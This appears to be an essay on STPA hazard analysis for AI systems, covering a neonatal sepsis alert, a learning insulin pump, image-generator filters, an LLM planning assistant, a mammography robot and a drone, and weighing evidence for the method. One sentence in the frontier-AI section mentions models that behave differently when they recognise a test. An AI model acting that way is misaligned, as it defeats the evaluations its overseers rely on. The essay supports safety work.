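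Each unsafe control action also gives a constraint on its controller. UCA-4, for example, means that the doctor must not continue antibiotics after tests have ruled out infection. Few doctors would disagree, and the rule alone is unlikely to change what they do. In the fourth step, the analyst looks for reasons a competent doctor might break it.

### Step 4: loss scenarios and constraints

A *loss scenario* explains how an unsafe control action could occur, or how a correct command could fail to take effect. Leveson and Thomas warn against merely listing single faults, such as "sensor failure", because a list does not show how several circumstances combine. The scenarios below are invented, though some resemble real events. Each leads to a constraint, and each constraint needs an owner with the authority to implement it.

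**Missing data (UCA-1).** A nurse takes the sensor off an infant's foot for a bath and puts it back loosely. The software fills the gap with the last normal readings, so the calculated risk stays low while the infant gets worse. Leveson and Thomas mention the danger that a controller may assume a default value when its feedback stops. The developers might miss this problem if they test only on complete recordings, because the model can be right about all of them. The developers are responsible for meeting the safety constraint that the software must show it has no current prediction when data are missing for more than a few minutes.

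**Silence as reassurance (UCA-3).** The alert has been right for months. One night an infant looks slightly pale, but there is no alert, so the doctor decides to wait until morning to order a blood test.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) reports experimental evidence that people react to silence in this way. In the experiment, 120 medical students prescribed drugs for imaginary patients on a simulated hospital system. Each case contained one drug that was dangerous for that patient. Without any alert system, the students missed the danger in 49% of cases. When an alert system was running but failed to warn them, they missed it in 78%, although they had been told that alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check. When the system warned them correctly, they prescribed the drug in only 8%.

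The experiment makes possible a rough estimate of what silence could cost. Suppose doctors recognise sepsis in time as often as the students caught the dangerous drug: 51% of the time without an alert system, 92% after a correct alert, and 22% when the system is running but silent. Without the system, they would recognise 51 of 100 infants with sepsis. With a model that flags 90 of them, they would recognise

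0.92 × 90 + 0.22 × 10 ≈ 85

With a model that flags 47, they would recognise about 55, which is hardly better than with no alert. If the model flagged fewer than about 41, the hospital would do better to switch it off. The rates for sepsis could be very different, because these rates come from students and from prescribing errors they could look up in a reference book. But a hospital that knows only the model's sensitivity can't tell whether the alert helps.

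The constraint is that nurses must check every infant for signs of sepsis at fixed times, with or without an alert, and that the screen must never label an infant "low risk". Its owner is the head of the ward, who can set the routine and insist on the change to the screen. Telling staff to be vigilant would be weaker, since Lyell and colleagues note that efforts to make people verify alerts have had limited success.

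**A binding alert (UCA-2).** After a death on the ward, management requires doctors to start antibiotics within an hour of any alert unless a senior colleague agrees to withhold them. At three in the morning, a junior doctor sees an alert for an infant who seems well. Giving the drug is easier than making an awkward call to the senior doctor.

American hospitals have had similar rules for adult patients. *Nurses vs. AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, recounts the experience of Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse in California who was sure that a sepsis alert was wrong because it did not account for her patient's leukaemia. Hospital rules required her to follow the protocol unless a doctor approved an exception, and she said she could have faced discipline if she had overridden the alert and been wrong. She drew the patient's blood, even though this put him at risk of infection.

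In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, Adam Hart, a Nevada nurse, describes a more dangerous case. A sepsis alert led a senior nurse to order intravenous fluids for a woman with very low blood pressure. Hart saw that she was on dialysis and refused, fearing that the fluid would end up in her lungs. A doctor who overheard the argument prescribed a drug to raise her blood pressure instead. These two nurses' accounts cannot show how often such conflicts occur, but they do show that a rule can lead staff to treat a prediction as an order.

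The constraint is that the clinician at the bedside must be able to decline an alert by recording a reason, without prior permission or fear of punishment. Hospital management owns this constraint, because neither the developers nor the junior doctor can change the rule. The drawback is that clinicians will sometimes decline a correct alert, as the students did, so someone should review the recorded reasons against the test results.

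**Alert stays on after negative tests (UCA-4).** A doctor starts an infant on antibiotics after an alert. Two days later, the blood culture is negative and the other tests find no infection. The model uses only heart rate and oxygen saturation, so these results do not affect its prediction. The infant's heart rate is still irregular for another reason, so the screen continues to show a high risk, and a doctor on the next shift continues the antibiotics. The safety constraint is that the screen must show the latest test results beside the alert, and a doctor must review the prescription within a set time after a negative result. The developers own the screen requirement, and the hospital pharmacist owns the review requirement.

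**A change that nobody reports (UCA-5).** The ward adopts a new treatment that raises infants' heart rates. Alarms double within a week, and tired staff begin to dismiss them. The developers see the increase in their log but do not know about the treatment, so they assume the ward has an outbreak.

Something similar happened when COVID-19 arrived. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike in sepsis alerts* reports that total alerts rose even though the hospitals had fewer patients. Nurses at Michigan Medicine said the level of alerts felt untenable. Some of the extra alerts may well have been correct, because COVID-19 can lead to sepsis, but the nurses had to respond to all of them. The constraint is that the ward must tell the developers before it changes its treatment or equipment, and the developers must then check the threshold against recent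 test results. The head of the ward is the owner of the notice, and the developers are the owners of the check. Management also has to name someone who can switch off the alert until the check is done.

**A correct alert that reaches nobody on duty.** The software detects an infant's sepsis early and sends the alert, but it goes to the phone of a doctor whose shift ended ten minutes before. This scenario involves no unsafe control action, and a test of the model would count the case as a success. *Constraint:* if nobody acknowledges an alert within a few minutes, the software must send it to a second person on duty. *Owner:* the hospital's IT department, which keeps the list of who is on duty.

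The same links are useful after an accident. If an infant dies following a misdiagnosis, investigators can work back from the doctor's decision to ask whether the fault lay in the training data, the model, the doctor's understanding of the alert, or a combination of these. An accuracy figure for the model doesn't show where the fault lay. *From Silos to Systems* argues that tracing the links makes it easier to find the people who can fix the problem.

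### Comparing the recommendations

Some recommendations address the same problem in different ways. Suppose the binding rule is in force and each of the invented model's 90 false alarms leads to a course of antibiotics. The developers could raise the threshold to reduce the false alarms to 45, but the model would then miss more infants with sepsis. Management could instead let doctors decline alerts, which might prevent most of the 90 courses without changing the model. The better choice depends on how well doctors distinguish false alerts from true ones, which the hospital would have to measure.

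STPA does not supply such measurements. Leveson and Thomas describe the requirements it produces as "functional but not probabilistic". The analysis shows that an alert could go to a doctor who has left, but not whether this would happen every week or once in ten years. The hospital would need at least rough estimates of frequency to decide which constraints to introduce first.

STPA would also not reveal that the model makes more mistakes with one group of infants than another. Suppose that 40 of the 100 infants with sepsis were born before 26 weeks of pregnancy, and that the model missed eight of them but only two of the other 60. Its overall sensitivity would be 90%, but it would be 80% for the most premature infants and 97% for the rest. Analysts can raise the possibility of such a difference, and the case study lists inadequate evaluation of the model's fairness as a hazard during development.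 But someone has to count the missed infants in each group to find out whether the difference exists.

| | Evaluating the model | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendations** | Change the threshold, collect more data, add signals, retrain, test at another hospital | Show when there is no prediction, keep up routine checks, let clinicians decline alerts, review antibiotics after negative tests, report changes in care, redirect unanswered alerts |
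| **What they change** | The model, its alarm threshold, and the evidence about its accuracy | The screen, the ward's routines, the hospital's rules, and communication between the ward and the developers |
| **Who must act** | The developers, with other hospitals supplying data | The developers, the head of the ward, hospital management, the pharmacist and the IT department |
| **What they miss** | How staff respond to an alert or to silence, the effect of a binding rule, and alerts that reach nobody | How often each scenario occurs, how accurate the model is for each group of infants, and whether the new constraints work in practice |

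## What hazard analyses of AI systems have found and recommended

*From Silos to Systems* analyses the sepsis alert and two other systems, a program that learns how much insulin to give a person with diabetes and a tool that turns written descriptions into pictures. It includes three control diagrams for each system, covering both its development and its use. Other teams have published analyses of software that reads company reports, a question-answering system for military planners, a robot that supports patients during breast X-rays, and a delivery drone. Most of their recommendations concern something other than the AI model, although an ordinary stress test could have produced the drone recommendations.

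### Controllers that learn

An artificial pancreas combines a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and a program that sets the dose. Researchers in Canada are developing a version that uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for good results, and adjusts itself to increase that reward. Nobody approves the individual doses. The researchers hope the device will suit patients whom clinical trials often leave out, such as people with other illnesses. Shalaleh Rismani, the study's lead author, met regularly for several months in 2023 with two reinforcement learning researchers, one of whom works on insulin dosing. They analysed the device's design, since it was still a research project and not in use.

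The hazard analysis found 17 unsafe control actions inside the device, all of which led to too much or too little insulin. Possible causes included a badly chosen reward, a faulty glucose sensor, a damaged tube and a pump out of sync with the program. Testing the dosing program in a simulator might expose the bad reward, but it would not expose the other faults, because the program can calculate the right dose for a false glucose reading or send the right command to a blocked tube.

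Engineers have used FMEA for decades to list failures such as broken sensors and tubes. The diagram of patient care produced less familiar findings. A doctor might prescribe the device to someone it does not suit, or avoid prescribing it to someone who would benefit. A family member might misread an alert. The diagram of the device also shows that the program and the pump receive information about the patient only through the glucose sensor. A patient who feels shaky and suspects that the sensor is wrong has no way to enter that information. A button that pauses the pump would be an obvious remedy, but no test of the dosing program would suggest one. The study does not make such recommendations, because its guideline omits the step of turning loss scenarios into requirements.

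In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) analysed a reinforcement learner that flies a simulated drone to deliver packages in a forest. They had trained the learner themselves, so they had complete access to it. They divided the mission into navigation, obstacle avoidance and landing, and reported results for obstacle avoidance. The drone flew around a tree in different winds, in batches of 20 simulated flights.

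| Wind speed (metres per second) | Successful flights |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

The drone succeeded on 90% of flights with three trees and no wind. Senczyszyn and colleagues recommend flying it only in winds up to 4.5 metres per second and around obstacles like those in its training. For wider use, they recommend more training with gradually stronger wind and a penalty for passing too close to obstacles. They leave the results of the retraining for a later paper.

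An ordinary stress test of the model would have led to much the same advice. The drone's neural network turns sensor readings directly into flight commands, so the team had no internal control structure to draw and used experiments to look for loss scenarios instead. Their analysis also leaves out people. A wind limit works only if a person or device measures the wind and keeps the drone on the ground when it is too strong. A fuller STPA would have covered who or what does this and what happens when the forecast is wrong.

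STPA gave the team something to measure besides success. The first step of the analysis had produced a constraint that the drone must stay at least 25 centimetres from any obstacle. In calm air the drone passed the tree every time, but it sometimes came closer than that, which the 100% success rate alone would not have shown.

Senczyszyn and colleagues ran too few flights to support their conclusion that the drone is safe to deploy within the recommended limits. Twenty flights without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 14%, with 95% confidence. If the result at 4.5 metres per second also comes from 20 flights, one of them failed, and the testers can rule out only rates above about 22%. The drone also broke its own distance limit under the easiest conditions.

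### Image generators and general-purpose models

For the picture tool, Rismani had no access to a particular company's product. She interviewed eight people and held a workshop with 15, drawing on developers of such tools and artists who use them. The analysis found 22 unsafe control actions in the filtering of training data, 16 in the assembly of a public demo from an image model and two safety filters, and 9 in a filmmaker's use of the demo to sketch scenes for a client. Each stage took 10 to 12 hours to analyze once the information had been gathered.

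Many of the problems were between two teams at the same company, a responsible-AI team that decides what the filters should block and a product team that builds the demo. If the responsible-AI team is overloaded, the product team has to go ahead with settings from an earlier product before the new rules arrive. If the product team never explains who the demo is for, the responsible-AI team can write only general rules. Testing the image model would reveal neither problem. Testing the finished demo might reveal that a filter blocks too much or too little, but the company could correct that filter and repeat the mistake in its next product.

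The analysis also led the researchers to consider that filters based on English words could affect how the language changes, a possibility they had not seen discussed before. A benchmark seems unlikely to have prompted this idea. It is unclear how much the effect matters, and the study gives no estimate.

An image generator has so many possible uses that it is hard to decide what a hazard analysis should cover. The researchers found that "use of the demo" was too vague to tell whether anyone could control a given hazard. They narrowed the analysis to making and sharing one storyboard, where the filmmaker chooses the prompts, filters screen the results, and somebody decides whether to publish. This made the analysis manageable but limited the findings to storyboards. A company whose tool also makes advertisements, school worksheets and fake holiday photographs would have to repeat the analysis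 for each use it considers important.

The same difficulty is greater for the most capable general-purpose models. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies STPA to a scenario from other researchers' sketch of a safety case. Mylius found that working through the control structure can reveal causes that an unstructured analysis may miss, and proposes using STPA to complement model evaluations and check what they cover. Part of the gain may come from the second look, since anyone who re-examines a scenario is likely to notice something new. The analysis also cannot establish how likely a model is to behave dangerously. That requires evidence about the model itself, which is hard to collect if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

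### How the method changed

*From Silos to Systems* presents PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), a guideline based on the researchers' experience. PHASE keeps the four steps of STPA but changes how analysts carry them out.

PHASE widens the range of losses that analysts consider. Besides deaths and injuries, they look for losses of performance, such as wasted time or a damaged reputation, and for social harms, such as discrimination or a loss of privacy. For the picture tool, they include losses of creativity and diversity. STPA already lets stakeholders choose any loss they want to prevent, so PHASE mainly adds reminders, including published lists of the harms that algorithms have caused.

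The more losses an analysis includes, the more its users need to rank them, and PHASE gives little help with ranking beyond suggesting a limit of ten losses. In the storyboard analysis, for example, one hazard is that the artist cannot create a video, so a client's vague instructions count as an unsafe control action. This is a real problem for the filmmaker, but a method designed for missiles is an odd way to address it.

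PHASE also allows for components whose role changes with the setting, as the sepsis alert's did when doctors had to obey it.

Its most distinctive addition concerns capabilities that advance beyond what their safeguards were designed to handle. Suppose a company sets its picture filter when the tool can produce only cartoons. An update then lets the tool make convincing photographs, and the unchanged filter allows a fake picture of a real politician at a crime scene, even though no component has failed. The guideline tells analysts to revise their work as the product changes, especially if the control diagram changes, but in this example the diagram still shows the same teams, filters and arrows. The company would need to test each new version for new abilities and repeat the hazard analysis when it finds one.

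The researchers also acknowledge that a diagram of commands and feedback represents a hierarchy better than it represents colleagues who decide together or influence one another informally. They add that the results depend on who does the analysis. Rismani carried out all three analyses, and her co-authors and outside experts checked them. The researchers suggest that several analysts should work separately and compare their lists.

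### Software that reads and answers

*Application of Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to the Mission Assurance* (Crombie and Byrne, 2023) is an internal analysis of software at the Aerospace Corporation, which advises the US government on space programmes. The software scans managers' weekly reports for problems that could affect several customers at once, such as a shortage of supplies at a launch base. One language model marks paragraphs with a negative tone. Another compares reports about different customers, and if two problems are at least 65% similar, the software passes them to a person.

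The first hazard on Crombie and Byrne's list is that managers leave bad news out of their reports. The models could classify every paragraph correctly and still miss a shortage that nobody reported. Crombie and Byrne propose that the chief engineer's office, which sponsored the software, should instruct managers to report problems and should track how many each source reports. An accuracy test would not lead to this recommendation, because testers take the reports as given. Other hazards include malicious code hidden in a model that the company downloaded, leaks of confidential information, and running costs that take money from more important projects.

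The analysts drew 13 control structures and derived 69 loss scenarios from unsafe control actions and 86 from other causes, such as a correct command that nobody carries out. The number of scenarios depends partly on how many structures they drew, because 39 scenarios came from applying the same three prompts to each structure. With 20 structures, those prompts would have produced 60 scenarios, even if the software were no more dangerous. The groups said to make up the 69 scenarios add up to 83, perhaps because some scenarios belong to more than one group.

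The analysis produced more than 100 recommendations, which Crombie and Byrne sort into nine themes without saying how many belong to each. Five themes mainly concern the organisation: early planning, staffing and policies, peer review, company-wide procedures, and the conduct of the sponsor. Three concern tuning and training the models, and one concerns the system's architecture. A good test of the models might have led to some of the tuning advice, such as a limit on false alarms, but not to the advice on who should review the design.

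Crombie and Byrne also began to analyse a planned system for finding faint objects in infrared images. They concentrated on the technical design and paid less attention to how the company would develop it. The main need they identified was for technical tools to help developers examine the images and the statistics from the system's monitors. They thus used the same method but produced a different kind of recommendation when they drew the boundary of the analysis differently.

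*Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems* (Schulker, 2024, of the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University) considers a proposed system that would answer questions about military planning orders, each of which can exceed 100 pages. One model converts text into lists of numbers that represent its meaning, a search component uses these to find relevant passages, and a large language model writes an answer from those passages. The loss to prevent is a planning decision based on false information.

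The analysis lists 17 unsafe control actions. Four belong to the language model: giving a false answer, answering too late, not answering, and revealing information it should keep private. A benchmark of factual accuracy covers only the false answer. Seven other actions concern converting text and searching for passages. The remaining six involve the wider system, including unauthorised access and users not checking the answers.

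Schulker then compared the 17 with the measurements that developers of language models commonly use. Some of these measurements had no bearing on the losses, and the research literature on language models was no help in measuring risks to computer and information security. Researchers have built many security tests for language models since that comparison in January 2024. It is still useful because it starts from the losses and identifies which measurements are relevant, so developers can see what their usual benchmarks leave out. Schulker's suggested constraints for preventing wrong answers are fairly conventional: choosing the data carefully, testing automatically, and deciding how often to retrain. The institute has continued this work and announced a webcast on applying STPA to the design, testing and operation of AI systems (SEI, 2026).

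### A robot that supports patients

Some people with weak upper bodies cannot hold the awkward position that a breast X-ray requires, and staff cannot hold them in it because of the radiation. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed robot that would support the patient instead. The robot estimates the patient's posture with heat sensors, and force sensors in its wrists help it hold her firmly but gently. The team includes a hospital radiographer and the robot's developers, and it consulted a charity for people with spinal injuries. The developers have tried a prototype on a mannequin and a researcher.

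The team used STPA only for the actions of radiographers and patients. For technical faults, they used Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD), in which analysts ask what would happen if each step of a process did not occur, occurred without reason, occurred too early or too late, or used a wrong value. STPA produced 35 unsafe control actions, 19 of which the team rated as highly hazardous. For example, a radiographer accepts the robot's estimate of the patient's posture before the patient has settled, or a frightened patient does not say she is in pain. Patients would encounter the robot about once every three years, so they could not learn how it behaves through practice.

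Stefanakos and colleagues then revised all 19 of their original requirements and added eight. One original requirement was for the robot to help the patient hold a posture to within five millimetres. The revised version also requires the robot to wait until her posture has been stable for a minimum time, and to pause if she moves. A new requirement keeps the X-ray locked until her posture is stable, the arms are still, she has agreed and the radiographer has confirmed. A test of the posture sensors could measure how often their estimates are within five millimetres, but it would not show that the robot should wait for the patient's agreement.

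Some of these safeguards still depend on how well the model works. For example, one requirement is that the arms must not adjust when the robot has low confidence in its posture estimate. This protects the patient only if confidence is usually low when the estimate is wrong, which the developers would have to test.

Locks can also cause delays. Suppose all four conditions for an X-ray are met, but the system recognises each one only 95% of the time, independently of the others. It would recognise all four on about 81% of attempts (0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81), so nearly one attempt in five would involve a needless wait. A patient who tires quickly could have to abandon the session as a result. The team rates many delays as an "annoyance", its mildest category, which may be too lenient for the people the robot is meant to help.

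The paper concludes that many hazards come from bad timing and misunderstanding instead of component failures. This is partly because the team applied STPA only to what people do, so that analysis was very unlikely to find sensor faults. Their SHARD table lists many sensor faults, calibration errors and software bugs. The study gives good evidence that people's reasonable actions can be dangerous at the wrong moment, but it cannot show that such hazards outnumber technical ones.

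### The kinds of change they recommend

The recommendations in these studies fall into six types. Changes to *architecture* add or rearrange safeguards, such as the X-ray lock. Changes to *feedback* give people or machines information they lacked. *Limits on use* restrict where or when the system operates. *Training of people* changes what staff or users know. *Organisational duties* assign people tasks, such as reviewing a design. *Model changes* alter the AI component through new data, new settings or retraining.

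Three of the studies give enough detail for a rough count. The mammography figures cover the 27 revised and new requirements, and the drone figures cover the four specific recommendations about wind, obstacles, further training and the distance penalty. For the Aerospace software, only the nine themes can be counted, each under its main subject.

| Type | Example | Mammography robot (27 requirements) | Aerospace software (9 themes) | Drone (4 recommendations) |
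|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Lock the X-ray until the patient is still | 19 | 1 | 0 |
| Feedback | Show when a posture estimate is provisional | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Limits on use | Fly only in light wind | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Training of people | Teach managers what to report | 0 | 0 (part of a staffing theme) | 0 |
| Organisational duty | Appoint independent reviewers | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Model change | Train the drone in stronger wind | 0 | 3 | 2 |

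About 70% of the mammography requirements thus concern architecture, and about 30% concern feedback. Several combine the two, such as one that makes the robot report an error and stop until somebody deals with it, so another reader might classify three or four of them differently. Five of the nine themes for the Aerospace software are organisational, but the themes may contain very different numbers of recommendations, so the share of organisational recommendations may not be 56%.

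The differences between the columns are too large to result from borderline cases. They mostly reflect what the analysts included in the system and how they worded their results. Stefanakos and colleagues wrote every recommendation as something "the system shall" do, which leaves no way to assign a duty to the hospital. They list time pressure and rushed work by radiographers among the causes, and respond by preventing the robot from continuing until the checks are complete. Nobody recommends longer appointments or more staff, although either might remove the reason for rushing.

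The small role of training is partly deliberate. Stefanakos and colleagues chose to build protection into the robot instead of relying on training alone, because even a well-trained radiographer can be tired or distracted. This makes sense for predictable mistakes, but training may be more useful where designers cannot build in protection, as when managers have to recognise which problems are worth reporting.

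None of the 27 mammography requirements changes a learned model, although the longer SHARD table suggests a more robust method for estimating posture. This isn't evidence that improving the model is unimportant, because an analyst looking for missing safeguards will naturally recommend safeguards, just as a tester looking for wrong answers will recommend a better model. A hospital with a limited budget would need to compare safeguards with model improvements, and none of the studies makes that comparison.

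### How far to trust the case studies

These studies generally come from people who wanted the method to succeed. The PHASE and drone teams were presenting their own versions of it. Crombie and Byrne set out to explore its usefulness and wrote in their slides that they "proved" it. A team that found nothing with STPA would have had little reason to publish, so the published cases probably make the method look more productive than it usually is.

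Any bias Crombie and Byrne may have toward STPA hardly matters for some claims. A single sound recommendation that no model test could have produced is enough to show that testing the model leaves a gap, and readers can check the reasoning themselves. For example, if managers leave bad news out of their reports, a program that reads only those reports will not find it.

The studies are much weaker evidence that STPA was necessary. People familiar with large organizations might have predicted without it that managers would hide bad news. Testing what STPA contributed would require similar teams to analyze the same system, some with the method and some without. The studies also don't estimate how often most of their scenarios would occur.

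The studies also do not report whether the recommendations reduced harm. The insulin program and the mammography robot were still under development, and the drone existed only in simulation. Schulker describes a proposal. The Aerospace slides list what the company should do but contain no later results, such as whether managers reported more problems after receiving new instructions. The company could easily measure this, since the proposed control structure already includes a count of negative items.

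Stefanakos and colleagues describe their requirements as a starting point for later testing, not a guarantee of safety. They plan usability studies, simulations and eventually clinical trials of the robot.

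## How well hazard analysis itself performs

A hazard analysis can produce a long list that looks thorough but omits a hazard that later kills someone. A good evaluation would measure how many real hazards the analysis found, how many it missed, how many of its entries were false alarms, and how long it took. Researchers often report hazards found and sometimes hours spent, but seldom false alarms. Missed hazards are the hardest to count because nobody has a complete list to check against.

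### Trials with a known answer

Hazard analysis can be tested by choosing a system that has already had an accident, hiding the accident from the analysts, and seeing whether they find its cause. Thomas (2018), who wrote the STPA handbook with Leveson, describes such a blind test in *Digital I&C*. It concerned the controls of a steam turbine that pumps emergency cooling water into a nuclear reactor. In the real event, the turbine ran too fast although no component had failed. Using STPA, the analysts identified the unsafe command, which was to open the turbine's valve further when the turbine was already running too fast. One of the 14 possible causes they listed appears to match the event: the signal that switches on the controller comes only after steam has started to flow.

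*Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* mentions a blind study in which the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) tested several methods on this type of cooling system. Thomas gives the result only for STPA, so his account doesn't show whether another method would also have found the late signal. EPRI's research on digital plant controls concluded that no single method could deal with all the hazards.

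*Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, 2021) reports on a larger exercise at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), where 59 staff attended training sessions. In the workshops, random groups of two to eight people applied STPA to two real control systems. Professional teams using standard methods had overlooked flaws in both systems, and these flaws had led to real events, but the groups did not know this. All the groups found real flaws, and groups of about four or more gave the most consistent results.

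This shows that people new to STPA can use it to find flaws that experts missed. It does not show that STPA is better than the experts' methods, because the organisers chose systems on which those methods had failed. Suppose two equally good methods each miss a random 20% of flaws. If researchers test the second only on flaws that the first missed, the second will find 80% of them and the first will have found none. A fair trial would also give the same systems to new teams using the older methods.

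The number of cases is also small. At a panel discussion recorded in the NRC's *Hazard Analysis for Nuclear Automation* (2022), Thomas said that nuclear engineers had tried STPA on more than a dozen such cases. By the formula for failure-free testing, even 12 successes in 12 independent, representative cases would rule out only miss rates above about 22%. The older methods may have no better evidence, though. The *STPA Primer*, an early guide, says that few of them have been scientifically evaluated.

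### Comparing lists

Researchers can also apply two methods to the same system and compare the results. At the NRC panel, Thomas cited an evaluation by the aircraft maker Embraer. In it, 44% of the results from the newer kind of hazard analysis overlapped with those of traditional techniques, 19% came earlier than they otherwise would have, and 37% were new.

These percentages don't count problems that the traditional techniques found and the newer analysis missed. Suppose the newer analysis found 100 problems, and the traditional techniques eventually found 63 of them. The newer analysis would have missed seven problems if the traditional techniques found 70 in total, but 137 if they found 200.

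*Assessment of Hazard Analysis Methods for Nuclear Power Cyber Security*, by Turner, Wheeler and colleagues, gives some reason to expect misses of this kind. They reviewed five methods that EPRI had compared, and judged that FMEA examines single component failures better than most other methods, while STPA is better for interactions but is not designed to analyse how components fail. They suggested combining the two, for example by using STPA to choose components for a detailed FMEA.

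Some comparisons do not measure how many hazards each method finds. *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (Sun and Li, 2021) compares four methods as applied to a car's automatic emergency brakes. In HAZOP (Hazard and Operability Analysis), analysts apply guide words such as "more" and "late" to each part of a process. In FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method), they study how ordinary variations in different activities can combine to cause trouble. Sun and Li judged the methods using a theory about why people accept and use new technology. This can help predict which method engineers would adopt, but a popular method can still miss important hazards.

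In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) compared ordinary STPA with their own version, also on emergency brakes. Their version adds data collection, model training and the neural network's layers to the control structure. They argue that modelling more control actions may help analysts find more unsafe ones. Only two of the 31 earlier papers they surveyed covered development as well as operation, so the extension fills a gap. But a larger analysis produces more entries whether or not they matter, as with the Aerospace software.

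Overlap between hazard analyses is hard to count because someone has to decide when two entries describe the same hazard. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, which compared STPA analyses by different language models. Their software first matched entries by identifier, and it reported total disagreement even where the models had only used different names for the same controllers. They then matched entries by shared words, but comparing them by meaning gave agreement rates 43 to 61 percentage points higher.

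### Hazards that everyone missed

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking the fish they catch, releasing them, and counting the marked ones in a second catch. The same calculation works for two teams of hazard analysts. If the teams find *n*₁ and *n*₂ hazards, and *m* hazards are on both lists, the estimated total is

*N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Suppose two teams each find 40 hazards, and 32 are on both lists. The estimated total is 50 hazards. Together the teams have found 48, so only two seem to be missing.

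The calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find. Suppose the system has 100 hazards. A trained team has an 80% chance of finding each of 50 of them, and no team would think of the other 50. Each team will still find about 40, with about 32 in common, and the estimate will still be 50. Littlewood described the same problem for separately written programs, which tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Adding a third team with similar training would not help much.

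Nuclear engineers often use two different designs for the same safety function, partly to protect against problems they have not thought of. An audience member at the NRC panel objected that relying on hazard analysis instead would mean assuming that nothing had been overlooked. Thomas replied that nobody on the panel wanted to abandon diverse designs, and that hazard analysis should complement them. He described a nuclear plant where equipment from two suppliers had passed every check, although both suppliers had overlooked the same dangerous interaction.

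Alan Wassyng, a specialist in safety-critical software at McMaster University, said that even a perfect hazard analysis would leave a role for diverse designs, and that his group had not yet managed to make the case for a system's safety without them. He conceded that there was very little experimental evidence for such designs. NRC staff in the 2021 exercise thought that current ways of checking a system would not be enough if a company used no diverse design and based its safety claim mainly on having found all the significant hazards.

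Safeguards such as the taxi's speed cap near schools reduce this risk, because they also limit the harm from causes that nobody listed.

### What it costs

Critics say that hazard analysis takes too long. Turner and colleagues say that examining each command, as STPA requires, is tedious for complex systems. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) cites earlier findings that STPA takes too much time for teams that release software quickly, and that developers often lack the expertise to use it.

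Google's experience suggests that hazard analysis can take modest effort. Mylius describes a pilot that Google published in 2021, in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects whose earlier discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This judgement was made in hindsight, and once people know how an incident happened, the cause is easy to spot in a list of defects. An early warning also prevents an incident only if somebody believes it and fixes the defect in time.

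Thomas, Klein and Holthaus (2026) give a more recent example in *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*. Google engineers took 26 engineer-hours to find seven critical flaws in a design that was already approved and ready to ship. They estimate that finding the flaws later would have taken weeks or months. The 26 hours probably do not include the time the engineers spent learning the method.

Thomas and colleagues also report that STPA several times identified a critical flaw weeks before the flaw caused a major outage. This is better evidence than the pilot's, because the prediction came before the event. Judging how good the predictions were would also require knowing how many predicted flaws never caused an outage and how many outages came from flaws nobody had predicted.

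### How much depends on the analyst

The NRC staff also worried that the quality of an STPA analysis depends on the competence of the analysts, and that the agency had no criteria for judging that competence. *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (Thomas and Young, 2026) describes Young's audit of a US government project that had spent several years applying STPA to an important information system. The project was not producing the expected results, even though its engineers were talented and experienced.

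The audit used SAE J3307, a standard for STPA that the engineering body SAE International released in March 2025. The standard sets out the steps an analysis must include and the results it must deliver, so that a customer can require them in a contract. The auditors checked the project against 70 items, two of which did not apply, and scored the rest from 0 for "not addressed" to 3 for "fully addressed". The project scored 0 on 57 items, 1 on ten, 2 on one and 3 on none, for a total of 12 points out of a possible 204, or about 6%.

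The team used STPA's vocabulary without carrying out most of its steps. Thomas and Young attribute this to the lack of an experienced facilitator, formal training, and a plan for reviews and quality checks. They acknowledge that the standard did not exist before March 2025, so the team could not have followed it from the start. The standard assesses the procedure and its records, so a low score does not measure how many hazards the team missed.

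Thomas and Young value the standard partly because, without it, people might have concluded that "STPA doesn't work". They have a point, since a badly executed analysis is weak evidence about the method. But if supporters blame every disappointing project on poor execution, no result could count against STPA. Auditors could avoid this by scoring how well projects followed the standard before anyone knows the outcome, then checking whether those that followed it had fewer unexpected accidents.

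Training and teamwork are the usual answers to the criticism that STPA depends on the analyst. Thomas and Young recommend two to five days of teaching, followed by a first project with a facilitator. They say the US Air Force followed this approach in about one to two weeks, before a flight test of an aircraft flown by AI. Both work professionally with STPA and would benefit from more demand for experts, but the NRC exercise also supports having a facilitator and a mixed team. Statistical testing also depends on people, who must choose the test cases and decide what counts as a failure.

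### Analyses by language models

Language models could make hazard analysis much cheaper. Hong and colleagues used the 2024 model GPT-4o to help analyse an app that recommends hiking trails. The model suggested 20 groups of people with an interest in the app. The analysis produced a list of 145 losses and 1,159 hazards for these groups within minutes, for less than $2. The model then merged the hazards into 50 under human supervision.

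Some of the hazards were useful, such as the danger that the app might recommend a trail in hazardous conditions. Others were missing features, such as a central dashboard for monitoring the app. Under Leveson and Thomas's rules, a missing dashboard would be a possible cause of a hazard, not a hazard itself. Hong and colleagues demonstrated the next steps on three hazards: poor personalisation, the missing dashboard, and no way for users to withdraw consent. They chose these only for demonstration, but a busy team could easily make the same choice and postpone analysing the danger of hazardous trails.

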